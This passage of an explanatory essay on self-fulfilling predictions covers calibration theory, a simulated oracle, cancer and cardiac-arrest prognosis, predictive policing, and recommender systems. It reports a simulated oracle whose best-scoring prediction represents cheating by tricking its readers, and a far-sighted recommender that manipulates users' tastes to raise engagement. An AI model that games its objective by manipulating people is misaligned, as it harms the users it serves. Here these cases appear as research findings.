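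In Perdomo's construction, an event's true chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is accurate. Suppose the forecaster chooses at random between 50% and 50.1%. The event then happens 51% of the time after the lower forecast and 49.1% of the time after the higher one, so the two errors cancel. A test can detect them only if it treats forecasts of 50% and 50.1% very differently. Moving the two forecasts closer together makes the errors as hard to detect as the forecaster likes.

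The expected squared penalty is about 0.25, practically the highest any forecast can receive in this example. The forecasts are almost identical every time, so they explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecaster who always announced 0% would see the event happen 1% of the time, and one who always said 100% would see it 99% of the time. Either would have an expected penalty of only 0.01.

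Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of 1,000 pupils will graduate. About 500 will graduate under the calibrated forecasts, about 10 if the forecast is always 0%, and about 990 if it is always 100%. The calibrated forecaster scores badly, and far fewer pupils graduate than could have. But always forecasting 0% would score as well as always forecasting 100%, so optimising the score would not protect the pupils.

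Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a forecaster that passes a suitable set of calibration tests is performatively stable. An auditor can therefore use such tests to certify that a forecaster is at or near a stable point, but not to tell whether that point is a good one.

### A simulated oracle

Stuart Armstrong simulated an oracle that does not realise its predictions affect the outcome, and called it "deluded". It predicts a number x between −5 and 5, and the outcome is scattered around an average that depends on x. The average is 2x + 2 for predictions up to −1 and x + 1 from there to 1. Above 1 it follows a downward-opening parabola. The amount of scatter also depends on the prediction. There are two fixed points, and the expected squared error varies widely:

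| Prediction | Average outcome | Expected loss | Position on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 9 | Lower limit |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0.25 | Not a fixed point |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | Repelling fixed point |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | Attracting fixed point |

The oracle starts with a random prediction and then always predicts the average of the outcomes it has seen. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 steps. In 69.3% of the runs it converged to 4, with a loss of 16. In the other 30.7% it got stuck at −5, with a loss of 9, and would have kept falling forever if the range had allowed. It never settled at −2, where an equally accurate forecast has a loss of 1.

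The split between the two results arises because the repelling fixed point at −2 divides the range into a lower part of length 3 and an upper part of length 7. If the starting points are evenly spread, about 30% of them lie in the lower part, where the outcomes pull the oracle down. In the runs that Armstrong plotted, learning made the oracle worse, since its loss was higher after it had converged than in the early steps.

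Armstrong also tested a program that tried the 11 whole numbers in the range and then repeated whichever had the lowest average loss. It chose −2 and −3 about equally often, each with a loss of 1. But a version that tried 101 values found a prediction near 2.5 with a loss of zero. Armstrong had included this point to represent an oracle that cheats, for example by tricking the people who read it. So the program with the most thorough search got the best score and was the most dangerous to people.

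Armstrong designed the curve to display many kinds of behaviour, so the percentages don't indicate how often real learners fail. The simulation also contains no people, and whether a prediction of 4 is worse for anyone than one of −2 depends on what the numbers measure. The simulation does show that an influence-blind learner can miss a low-loss fixed point because that point is repelling.

### Forecasts with no link to the original facts

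In Armstrong's example, a perverse donor always gives £1 less than the charity predicts. The only accurate prediction is zero, however much the donor would have given if the charity had made no prediction. This would still be true if the donor gave only a penny less than predicted. Even a tiny gap between prediction and outcome can move a learner across the whole range of possible predictions if the gap is always in the same direction.

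Accepting slightly wrong predictions does not restore the link. If any prediction within £1 counts as accurate, every amount up to £2,000,000 passes. Armstrong notes that one could just as easily invent a donor who stays within £1 of the prediction for some amounts and within £2 for all the others. Only the first group of amounts would then count as accurate, regardless of the amount on the original cheque.

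However, the example depends on a donor with no attachment to the original plan. Suppose instead that the donor takes a weighted average, with 99% of the weight on the prediction and 1% on the originally planned cheque of £1,000,000, and then subtracts £1. The only accurate prediction is now £999,900. The feedback has turned a £1 reduction into a £100 reduction, but the forecast is still very close to what the donor meant to give.

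Armstrong concedes that real donors are more like this one. Several people usually deliberate over a large donation with a particular purpose in mind, and nobody can give more than they have. Most self-confirming forecasts should therefore end up fairly close to what donors would have given without a forecast.

Forecasts that suggest a new course of action are still the exception, and they can be optimistic. Armstrong imagines a company that makes $100,000 a year. Its owner hears a forecast that next year's profit will be $10 million, looks for any project that could earn that much, finds one very risky gamble, and cancels everything else to pay for it. If the gamble succeeds, the forecast was accurate, although nobody would have taken the gamble without the forecast.

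### What weak influence guarantees

There is also a mathematical reply to Miller and Perdomo's examples. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that when influence is weak, every stable model is close to every performatively optimal one. The distance between the two models is at most 2Lε/γ, where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, γ is the curvature of the loss, and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change.

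The proof weighs the cost of switching from the stable model to the optimal one against the benefit:

1. On the stable model's data, the switch raises the expected loss by at least γd²/2, because the stable model is at the bottom of a curve.
2. The switch also changes the data, which can lower the expected loss by at most Lεd.
3. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so the benefit must cover the cost. Hence γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

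When the forecast is a single probability scored with the Brier score, the limit is the steepest slope of the response map. If the slope never exceeds 0.05, an accurate forecast is within five percentage points of the best-scoring one.

In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends slightly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The accurate forecast, which is the fixed point, is about 72.2%. The best-scoring forecast is 75%, although heads then comes up 72.5% of the time. Settling at the fixed point barely raises the forecaster's expected penalty, from 0.2000 to 0.2006.

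The bound is useless for the trader, where L is 10, ε is 0.75 and γ is 1. It requires the stable bet to be within 15 of the best one, but no bet is more than 10 from 0, so every bet in the range satisfies it. In this family of examples, the bound becomes uninformative at the same strength of influence that makes the stable model the worst one.

Changing the training method does not remove the gap between the stable model and the optimum. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) analyses full retraining and gradient descent in a version of the problem that allows for errors in the estimated data. Both methods converge to the same stable model, and the paper describes the gap as a property of the problem that does not depend on the algorithm.

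The bound of Perdomo and colleagues concerns the learner's score, but weak influence also limits harm to people. If the slope of the response map never exceeds 0.05, no two forecasts can lead to probabilities more than five percentage points apart. The accurate forecast therefore leads to an outcome within five points of the best that any forecast could bring about. There is also only one accurate forecast, so no better fixed point exists. This reasoning does not compare the accurate forecast with publishing no forecast, since publishing any forecast at all might change what people do. Even a five-point difference could mean 50,000 extra defaults among a million borrowers.

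Influence can also be large. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term performative power for the most a firm could change people's behaviour, on average, by changing its algorithm. They describe online experiments in which ranking a search result lower could cut clicks on the top position by up to 66%. Combining this with assumptions about where a price-comparison site gets its visitors, they estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic. The estimate concerns search rankings rather than a published forecast, but predictions commonly reach people through such rankings.

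### Why the data do not reveal the problem

A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data after deployment and seeing whether another model would fit them better. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that checking whether the model is optimal would require comparing it with every other model, each on the data that would result from deploying it. The deployed model's data generally contain no information about what would happen under the other models.

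A lender's records can fit two explanations equally well, leaving the lender with no way to tell from them which is true. Let x be an applicant's risk of default as judged from their finances, and p the risk that the lender's model predicts. Under the first explanation, predictions have no effect, and the true chance of default is x. Under the second, a higher predicted risk leads to a higher interest rate, and the true chance is 0.5x + 0.5p. The lender's model predicts p = x, which is the only fixed point under either explanation.

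Applicants for whom x is 40% default 40% of the time in either world. In the first world, changing the lender's predictions would not change this rate, but in the second, a prediction of 0% would have cut it to 20%. The records are identical in both worlds, and collecting more of them would not distinguish the two, because the model gives every applicant with the same finances the same prediction.

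Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a model always makes the same prediction for people with the same features, its data cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features, unless the developer can assume something more about how the two work. They identify three situations in which the data can separate them:

- the model's predictions include some randomness;
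- the predictions fall into a few categories, so the developer can compare people just above and just below a cut-off;
- the model is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes.

All three work only if the developer recorded the predictions, and the last two also assume that predictions and features affect the outcome separately. Randomness is the most reliable, but for a lender it would mean assigning interest rates at random, which regulations currently prevent.

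The third situation works because a complicated model's predictions can differ in shape from the direct effect of the features. If the direct effect of a feature is linear but the predictions follow a curve, any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions. This difference in shape disappears at a fixed point. Suppose the average outcome is g(x) + βp, where g(x) is the direct effect of the features and p is the prediction. An accurate prediction satisfies p = g(x) + βp, so p = g(x)/(1 − β). The predictions are then proportional to the direct effect, and the data are not enough to separate the two effects.

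Such data can easily mislead an outside observer. Perdomo notes that the outcomes behave as if they were drawn at random from the forecaster's own probabilities, so the forecaster seems to predict very well and to have no influence on the outcomes. This impression becomes more convincing as the forecaster's record grows.

The best evidence of harm appears before the learner settles. The trader's profit fell after every change of bet, although the earlier data had pointed to an increase. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate the size of this kind of gap when influence is linear. Under squared error, a new model's loss exceeds the loss estimated from the old data by the square of the influence times the average squared change in the predictions. If the influence is 0.5 and the predictions change by 20 percentage points, the extra loss is 0.01. If they change by 2 points, it is 0.0001. As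 retraining converges, the predictions stop changing, so this evidence disappears.

Developers may miss the warning even while it lasts. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that experiments on deployed models are rare, partly because people can take years to respond. A borrower may not apply for another loan until long after the bank has changed its model, and by then interest rates, wages and the bank's other customers will have changed too.

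## Accurate predictions that harm people in medicine and policing

Hospitals and police forces use models trained only to fit past records, not to produce forecasts with particular effects. But doctors and officers act on the forecasts, and their actions can change what happens to people or only what the records contain.

### Treating the patients with the best prospects

Van Amsterdam and colleagues study models that estimate a patient's chance of some outcome, such as surviving for six months. Hospitals often set a threshold for this estimate and treat only the patients on one side of it. They give cholesterol-lowering drugs to the patients at highest risk, but may reserve scarce or unpleasant treatments for patients who are likely to do well. In small cell lung cancer, doctors use prognostic scores partly to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook.

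In the main example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and continues radiotherapy only for patients with higher predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them get lower predictions, but these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit and keeps giving it to those who gain nothing from it.

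To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and the hospital treats only those with a predicted chance of survival above 60%.

| Tumour growth | Predicted survival | Survivors when all get treatment | Treatment under the new rule | Survivors under the new rule | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 70 | Yes | 70 | 70% |
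| Fast | 50% | 50 | No | 20 | 20% |

The new rule causes 30 extra deaths, yet the AUC, the most popular measure of accuracy, improves. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. With two groups, it is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast-growing ones. It rises from (70/120 + 50/80)/2, or 0.60, to (70/90 + 80/110)/2, or 0.75.

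### When harm leaves the ranking intact

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than before. AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, not whether its predicted probabilities are accurate.

The theorem assumes that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, that the new rule treats just one of two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, the model is always self-fulfilling if the hospital treats the group with the higher predicted survival and the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of surviving.

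Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this case by case, since the new rule changes treatment for only one group. A hospital that used to treat everyone now withholds treatment from the group with the lower predicted survival, and that group's survival falls or stays the same. A hospital that used to treat no one now treats the group with the higher predicted survival, and that group's survival rises or stays the same. In both cases, any change in survival widens the gap that the model predicted, so the AUC rises whether the new rule caused deaths or prevented them.

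The theorem does not depend on how accurate the model was on the old data, so a model that was excellent before deployment can be just as harmful as a poor one. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1 after deployment. They also found such models when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, a case the theorem does not cover.

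A model's AUC can fall because a hospital used its predictions to prevent harm. Suppose 30 of 100 patients the model labels high-risk and 10 of 100 it labels low-risk would have a heart attack without treatment. The hospital starts giving the high-risk group a drug that cuts its heart attacks to 12. The model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.53 because the two groups now have similar outcomes. If the hospital then withdrew the model for poor performance, the high-risk group would go back to having 18 more heart attacks.

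### Why updating the model does not help

Hospitals can also check calibration, meaning whether the predicted percentages match the outcomes, although medical studies do this much less often. The radiotherapy model would fail, since it predicted 50% survival for patients of whom only 20% survived. But the heart-attack model would fail too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show why, using the relation

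change in survival = change in treatment × effect of treatment

A model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if this product is zero for every group, which means that either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where it made no difference. A calibrated model that changes outcomes, for better or worse, therefore loses its calibration.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse only a single deployment, but the table shows what would happen if the hospital followed the common advice to update a model whose performance has slipped. The retrained model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, so the hospital would continue to withhold treatment and 20% would survive, which is a harmful fixed point. The model's average squared penalty would be 0.185, better than the 0.23 from when every patient was getting radiotherapy.

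With a threshold of 40% instead of 60%, this group would have two fixed points. A model that predicts 50% leads to treatment and 50% survival, while one that predicts 20% leads to no treatment and 20% survival. If the hospital trained its first model on a small, unlucky sample and got an estimate of 35%, it would stop treating these patients and the next model would predict 20%. As long as the hospital followed the rule, it would get no more data on how these patients do with treatment.

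Harm from predictions that are too optimistic is easier to notice. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives the example of pneumonia patients whom a model rates as low-risk. If the rating misleads a hospital's triage, the patients do worse than predicted, and the error appears in the data. Retraining can also make predictions too optimistic. Fybish and Susnjak note that a model retrained on patients whom an intervention has helped may underestimate the risk to similar patients who don't receive it.

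Testing a model on past patients, even at other hospitals, cannot show that acting on its predictions will help patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise US and European regulators' guidance because the monitoring it describes mostly concerns predictive performance. They want hospitals to track changes in treatment and patient outcomes instead, ideally in a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers.

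They also recommend models that predict what would happen with and without treatment. For fast-growing tumours, such a model would predict 50% with treatment and 20% without, so doctors could see the benefit. But training it requires large randomised trials, or records of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

### Life support after cardiac arrest

Doctors' own predictions can create the same loop without a computer model. Many people are still in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. According to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* (2023), the most common cause of death among these patients is the withdrawal of life support because doctors predict a poor neurological outcome.

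*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient called Hans, whose doctors expect him to have an extremely poor quality of life if he ever wakes. The doctors and his family decide to let him die. Mertens and colleagues think this can be a highly reasonable decision, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

Death rates after doctors withdraw life support are poor evidence that the prognosis was correct. In *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (2026), 68 of the 69 patients whose doctors withdrew life support on neurological grounds died in hospital, but most would probably have died without life support even if the prognosis had been mistaken.

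In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many comatose patients might have recovered with full treatment. Of 2,391 patients at one centre, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 became brain-dead or left hospital unresponsive. The other 1,431 died, and nobody could be sure what full treatment would have achieved for them. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after doctors had limited their treatment.

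The observed outcomes show only that the true rate of good outcomes was between 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have.

Elmer and colleagues therefore asked 38 experts to review the deaths, usually with three or four experts per case. Each expert estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

| Chance of recovery | All experts below this | At least one expert at or above it | All experts at or above it |
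|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 | 913 | 227 |
| 5% | 988 | 443 | 70 |
| 10% | 1,228 | 203 | 18 |

In 64% of the deaths, at least one expert estimated that the patient had a 1% or greater chance of recovery. If all 913 patients had had a 1% chance, only about nine would have recovered. The median estimate was below 1%, so most of these patients probably had very little chance of recovering.

The experts may also have been wrong. They knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in a system that hides mistaken prognoses. When Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts, every expert put the chance of recovery above 25%. But no similar check is possible for patients who died after withdrawal.

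The timing of decisions to withdraw life support is a reason for concern. A quarter of the withdrawals for neurological reasons came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest, while a quarter of the patients with good outcomes took more than 91 hours to wake. *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy* (2023) examined 510 decisions about patients whom doctors had resuscitated with a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs. Doctors made more of these decisions on the first day than on any other, and cited a poor neurological prognosis for 300 of the 510.

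Some evidence counts against this concern. At the hospital studied in *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (2021), doctors combined several kinds of test and usually waited at least seven days. They kept some patients on life support despite poor findings, and none of them made an unexpected late recovery. This is reassuring about a slow and careful procedure, but much less so about decisions made on the first day. The patients who stayed on life support may also have differed from those whose life support was withdrawn.

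Studies from places where law, religion or custom rules out withdrawing treatment avoid part of the problem, but Elmer and colleagues warn that doctors there may still treat patients less intensively if they expect them to die. Researchers can also delay the decision. The trial protocol in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025) calls for a neurological assessment 72 hours after patients enter the trial, and forbids withdrawing treatment earlier merely because doctors presume a poor outcome. Waiting should prevent some mistakes, but any that remain still go undetected if treatment is withdrawn later.

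Some patients have probably died because of a mistaken prognosis. The number is unknown, and better statistics on the same deaths would not reveal it.

### Sending police where the records are

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study software that uses past incidents to decide where to send patrols. In their simplest model, one officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn represents the incident records:

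1. The urn holds a red ball for each incident on record in A and a black ball for each one in B.
2. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the officer to the matching district.
3. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the district's crime rate.
4. If the officer finds one, the police add another ball of the same colour.

Crime in the district that the officer does not visit that day adds nothing to the urn. If crime is equally common in both districts, the share of red balls settles at a random level, with odds that depend on the starting records. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share is equally likely, so one of two identical districts could easily end up with 90% of the patrols.

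Suppose instead that the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be in proportion to crime, so A should get about 48% of them. But if x is A's current share of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

When A's share is at the correct 48%, A is expected to supply only 45% of newly recorded crime. B has more crime per visit and gets more visits, so the model counts its higher crime rate twice. A's share then falls, the officer visits A less often, and the share falls further. The fixed points are 0, which is attracting (slope 0.91), and 1, which is repelling (slope 1.1). Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, all the patrols eventually go to B.

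This drift can take a very long time, because B's records must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of A's records to B's halves. The drift is faster if the crime rates differ more or the software discards old records.

Their simulations use Oakland drug-crime data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac compiled for a 2016 study. The district with the most records had 609 past incidents, while one chosen at random had 7. Drug use estimated from public health surveys differed much less, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. Assigning officers in proportion to these estimates would have sent 61% of them to the first district. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn model converged to sending every officer to that district.

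Police also record crimes that residents report, and these don't depend on where officers go. Including them limits the drift but doesn't remove the bias. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the 10% and 11% example, A settles at 46% of the patrols, close to the correct 48%. If B's crime rate is 20% instead of 11%, A should get 33% but settles at 27%. Even these results assume that residents report crime at its true rate in both districts.

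The proposed correction is to discard some records of the crimes that officers discover. After each discovery, the police draw a second ball and add the new record only if the two colours differ. If 90% of patrols go to A, they keep 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B. A's chance of gaining a ball is then its crime rate times 0.9 × 0.1, and B's is its crime rate times 0.1 × 0.9. These multipliers are equal, so new records arrive in proportion to crime. However, the police discard most of their data when patrols are very uneven. They could instead keep every record but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

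Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles and other US cities were using. They ran 300 one-year simulations, training the software each day on the previous 180 days of data. The patrol shares varied wildly between runs and did not converge to the right level without the correction, but with it they fluctuated noisily around roughly the right level. The correction changes only the software's input data, so a police force could apply it without access to the software's internal workings.

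### Changed outcomes and changed records

In the urn model, patrols have no effect on crime. The loop is therefore self-fulfilling only if the software predicts recorded incidents. A forecast that most crime will happen in one district remains false, even though most recorded crime comes from there and seems to confirm it.

Because the policing forecast is false, it is easier to correct than the radiotherapy model. A survey of true crime rates could reveal the error, and reweighting the records could remove it. The patients who went without radiotherapy really did die, so even a careful audit of their deaths would only confirm the prediction. But a false forecast can still do serious harm. Residents of one district may face far more stops and arrests than its crime rate would justify, while victims in the other get less protection.

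Real patrols may also deter crime, which would make the forecast partly self-negating. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail if discovered and reported crimes do not follow the true crime rates.

Predicting that someone will commit a crime can make the crime more likely. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024), in *Making a Murderer*, consider tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In their invented example, an 18-year-old with no criminal record gets a high risk score, so a judge sends him to prison instead of giving him probation. He joins a gang there for protection, and after his release he kills someone during a robbery. The score was correct, but he might never have killed anyone if the judge had not relied on it.

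Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending after probation and a 50% chance after prison, and judges imprison anyone with a score above 40%. A score of 30% would lead to probation and a score of 50% to prison, so either score would be accurate. A developer who compared the predictions with later convictions would have no reason to prefer the lower score.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer this as a possible mechanism and do not claim to have found a real case. There is evidence for both steps. Judges say they use risk scores, mostly to give low-risk defendants milder sentences but sometimes to give high-risk defendants harsher ones. Several studies also find that people who went to prison reoffend more than similar people who did not.

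The main reason to doubt that risk scores in sentencing are self-fulfilling is that the deployed tools often have little effect. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies from 2018 and 2022 in which the tools frequently failed to reduce imprisonment or reoffending, and judges often departed from their recommendations. A score cannot affect the outcome it predicts if judges ignore it. However, a small average effect could conceal milder sentences for some defendants and harsher ones for others, so the scores may still harm individuals.

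### What developers and users owe

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that developers and users of risk tools have a duty to find out how a tool's predictions may change behaviour and take this into account in decisions, and a duty to answer for the harm if they fail to. To meet the first duty, developers would have to explain how the tool calculates a score and how it interacts with its surroundings, including courts and prisons. Ideally, they would separate the risk a defendant already poses from the risk that a sentence based on the score would add.

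Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, extend responsibility to regulators and policy-makers. They argue that research on algorithmic fairness has focused on bias and discrimination and paid little attention to predictions that shape their own outcomes. They call on researchers to investigate and manage such predictions. This seems right for the radiotherapy model, which could be unbiased across demographic groups and still lead doctors to withhold radiotherapy from the patients who need it.

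It is harder to say what a responsible developer should do about a prediction's influence on outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak recount Khosrowi's criticisms of the two usual answers. If developers use predictions to bring about good outcomes, their values may distort the predictions and make them less credible. If they try to cancel the influence, they may lose benefits such as the follow-up care that readmission warnings prompt.

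## Recommendation systems that polarise or narrow their users

A recommender acts on its own predictions, whereas predictions made for doctors and judges change nothing until those people act on them. It estimates how likely a user is to click on each item, shows the items with the highest estimates, and learns from the resulting clicks. This process may never account for what the user will like next month.

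A recommender like this can still change people's tastes. Suppose a new user of a video service is equally interested in cooking and politics, but happens to click on politics more often in the first week. The recommender raises its estimate of their interest in politics and shows them more political videos. If watching these makes the user more interested in politics, their new clicks confirm the higher estimate. They also see fewer cooking videos and may lose interest in them. A few months later the estimates are accurate, but if the user had clicked more on cooking in the first week, they might have become a cooking enthusiast instead, with equally accurate estimates.

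The loop depends on exposure strengthening interest. People can also get bored with seeing the same thing, and boredom works in the opposite direction.

### A model of drifting interests

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's interest in a topic with a single number μ, which is positive if the user likes the topic and negative if not. When the service shows the topic, the user clicks with probability

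φ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ))

An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, an interest of 1 gives 73%, and an interest of −1 gives 27%. Each showing then changes the interest:

- μ becomes μ + δ if the user clicks;
- μ becomes μ − δ if the user does not.

The number δ measures how strongly exposure affects interest in that topic. The average change per showing is

δφ(μ) − δ(1 − φ(μ)) = δ(2φ(μ) − 1)

If δ is positive, interest tends to rise when the user clicks more than half the time and fall when they click less than half the time. A click rate of 50% is therefore a repelling fixed point, and the rate moves towards 0% or 100%.

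Suppose δ is 0.01 and a user starts with an interest of 0.5, clicking 62% of the time. At the average rate of change, the user will click 95% of the time after about 430 showings. A user who starts at −0.5 will go from 38% to 5% over the same number of showings. Luck matters more for users who start closer to zero. Someone who starts at 0.05 likes the topic slightly but has about a 31% chance of ending up with a strong dislike of it.

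Jiang and colleagues prove that interests can go to extremes under much more general rules than this one. If the service keeps showing the topic forever, interest will eventually rise or fall without limit under these conditions:

- There is some level of interest at and above which a showing always has a chance of raising interest, and at and below which it always has a chance of lowering it.
- No single showing changes interest by more than a fixed amount.
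- When interest is high enough, the average change is greater than some positive constant, and when interest is low enough, the average change is equally clearly negative.

The first condition, together with a technical continuity assumption, guarantees only that interest will at some point pass any given limit, after which it may return within that limit.

If δ is negative, as with a user who gets bored, each click lowers interest and the average change pulls the click rate back towards 50%, so the third condition fails. In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so exposure was self-correcting for about half of the topics. They state that every topic's interest goes to an extreme, but their theorem supports this only for topics with a positive δ. How far the model applies to real people therefore depends on which topics interest them more with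 exposure, and this cannot be determined from the model.

Jiang and colleagues simulated a service that had 100 topics and showed five at a time for 5,000 rounds, and they compared five ways of choosing the topics. Picking the topics with the highest δ, which also maximises clicks in the long run, drove interests to extremes fastest. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five was second, followed by two standard learning algorithms that have to discover the user's interests from clicks. Choosing at random was slowest. All the recommenders except the random one soon narrowed to about five topics.

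Better predictions therefore narrowed users' interests faster, even when the recommender based its choices only on current interests. Small random errors made that recommender drive interests to extremes faster, because it came across topics in which interest responded more strongly to exposure, but larger errors slowed it down. A steady supply of new topics stopped the drift for the random recommender and the two learning algorithms, but not for the two recommenders that started with knowledge of the user.

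### Narrowing without polarisation

Polarisation is only one way for tastes to lose variety. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's taste as an arrow p of length 1, whose direction records how much the user likes various features, such as comedy or violence in films. Each item is an arrow q of the same length. The user's liking for the item is p·q, the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 for a perfect match and negative for an item the user dislikes. After a recommendation, the taste becomes

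p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1, where η measures how easily the user's tastes change. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

The update multiplies the part of p that lies along q by 1 + η and leaves the rest unchanged, so it divides the tangent of the angle between p and q by 1 + η. If η is 0.1 and the user's taste starts 60° away from an item, recommending that item 24 times reduces the angle to 10°, and the user's liking for it rises from 0.50 to 0.98. If the angle starts at 120°, the same 24 recommendations increase it to 170°, and the user's taste becomes nearly opposite to the item.

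A recommender can therefore do well by finding any item the user likes even slightly and repeating it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the recommender's total shortfall from a perfect score stays below a fixed limit, however long the repetition continues. Starting with an item closer to the user's taste would lower that limit, but searching for one gains little, because the user's taste will come to match the repeated item anyway.

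If a service repeatedly shows each of a million users whichever of ten items is closest to their tastes, those tastes will cluster around the ten items. Dean and Morgenstern call this local loss of variety "mode collapse". It can happen without users splitting into two hostile camps, so a survey of polarisation could miss it.

### Was the myopic recommender safer?

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares myopic and far-sighted recommenders on the same simulated population. Each user's taste is a point on a circle, and content is spread evenly around the circle. Most users start near 130°. They choose items close to their taste, with some randomness. Their choices are most consistent when their taste is near 270°, with a weaker peak in consistency near 80°. A recommender can therefore get the most engagement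 from users whose tastes have moved to 270°.

Simulated users expect future selections to resemble whatever was most common in the last one. They tend to adopt tastes that those selections would satisfy, while giving some weight to their existing tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

Both recommenders used reinforcement learning. The myopic one gave no weight to future engagement, while the far-sighted one weighted engagement at each step at 99% of the step before. Carroll and colleagues measured how well the items users chose matched the users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained versions of both recommenders to do well on all three measures, weighted equally. The results are averages over 1,000 simulated runs,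 and the totals differ slightly from the sums of the rounded figures.

| Recommender | Match with current tastes | Match with starting tastes | Match with tastes under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, all three measures | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
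| Far-sighted, all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

When both recommenders were trained only for engagement, the myopic one was safer. The far-sighted one got 31% more engagement by moving users to one small region of the circle, where they chose items that would have been worth nothing to them under their original tastes. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but much less strongly. With random recommendations, users drifted the other way, towards 80°.

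The myopic recommender was safer than the far-sighted one, but that is a low standard. With their original tastes, users would have valued the items they chose from the myopic recommender only about a third as much. Like the simulated recommender of Krueger and colleagues, it changed its users without any incentive to do so.

The bottom two rows show a disadvantage of myopia. When the score included the other two measures, the far-sighted recommender did better than the myopic one because it could plan a series of recommendations that kept tastes from shifting. A myopic recommender can't plan to prevent these shifts, just as it can't plan to manipulate people.

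Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a far-sighted system would have a reason to manipulate its users, and they caution that not all real services will create such a reason. Their measures also count any departure from users' starting or "natural" tastes as suspicious, although people can have good reasons to change. They intend the measures as a warning that a recommender needs investigation.

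A developer of a real service would have to estimate these effects from click records. Carroll and colleagues tested this with a neural network that learned from simulated clicks. The network ranked the recommenders correctly, but it understated the problem with the far-sighted, engagement-only recommender, estimating its total at 8.91 instead of 6.33.

### When poorly served users leave

A service can also reach a harmful fixed point without changing anyone's tastes. If the users it serves badly leave, the next version of its model will fit the users who remain and serve people like those who left even worse.

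Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this with a retention function ν, which gives the share of a group that stays after experiencing a given average loss. A group's size in the next round is

current size × ν(loss) + new arrivals

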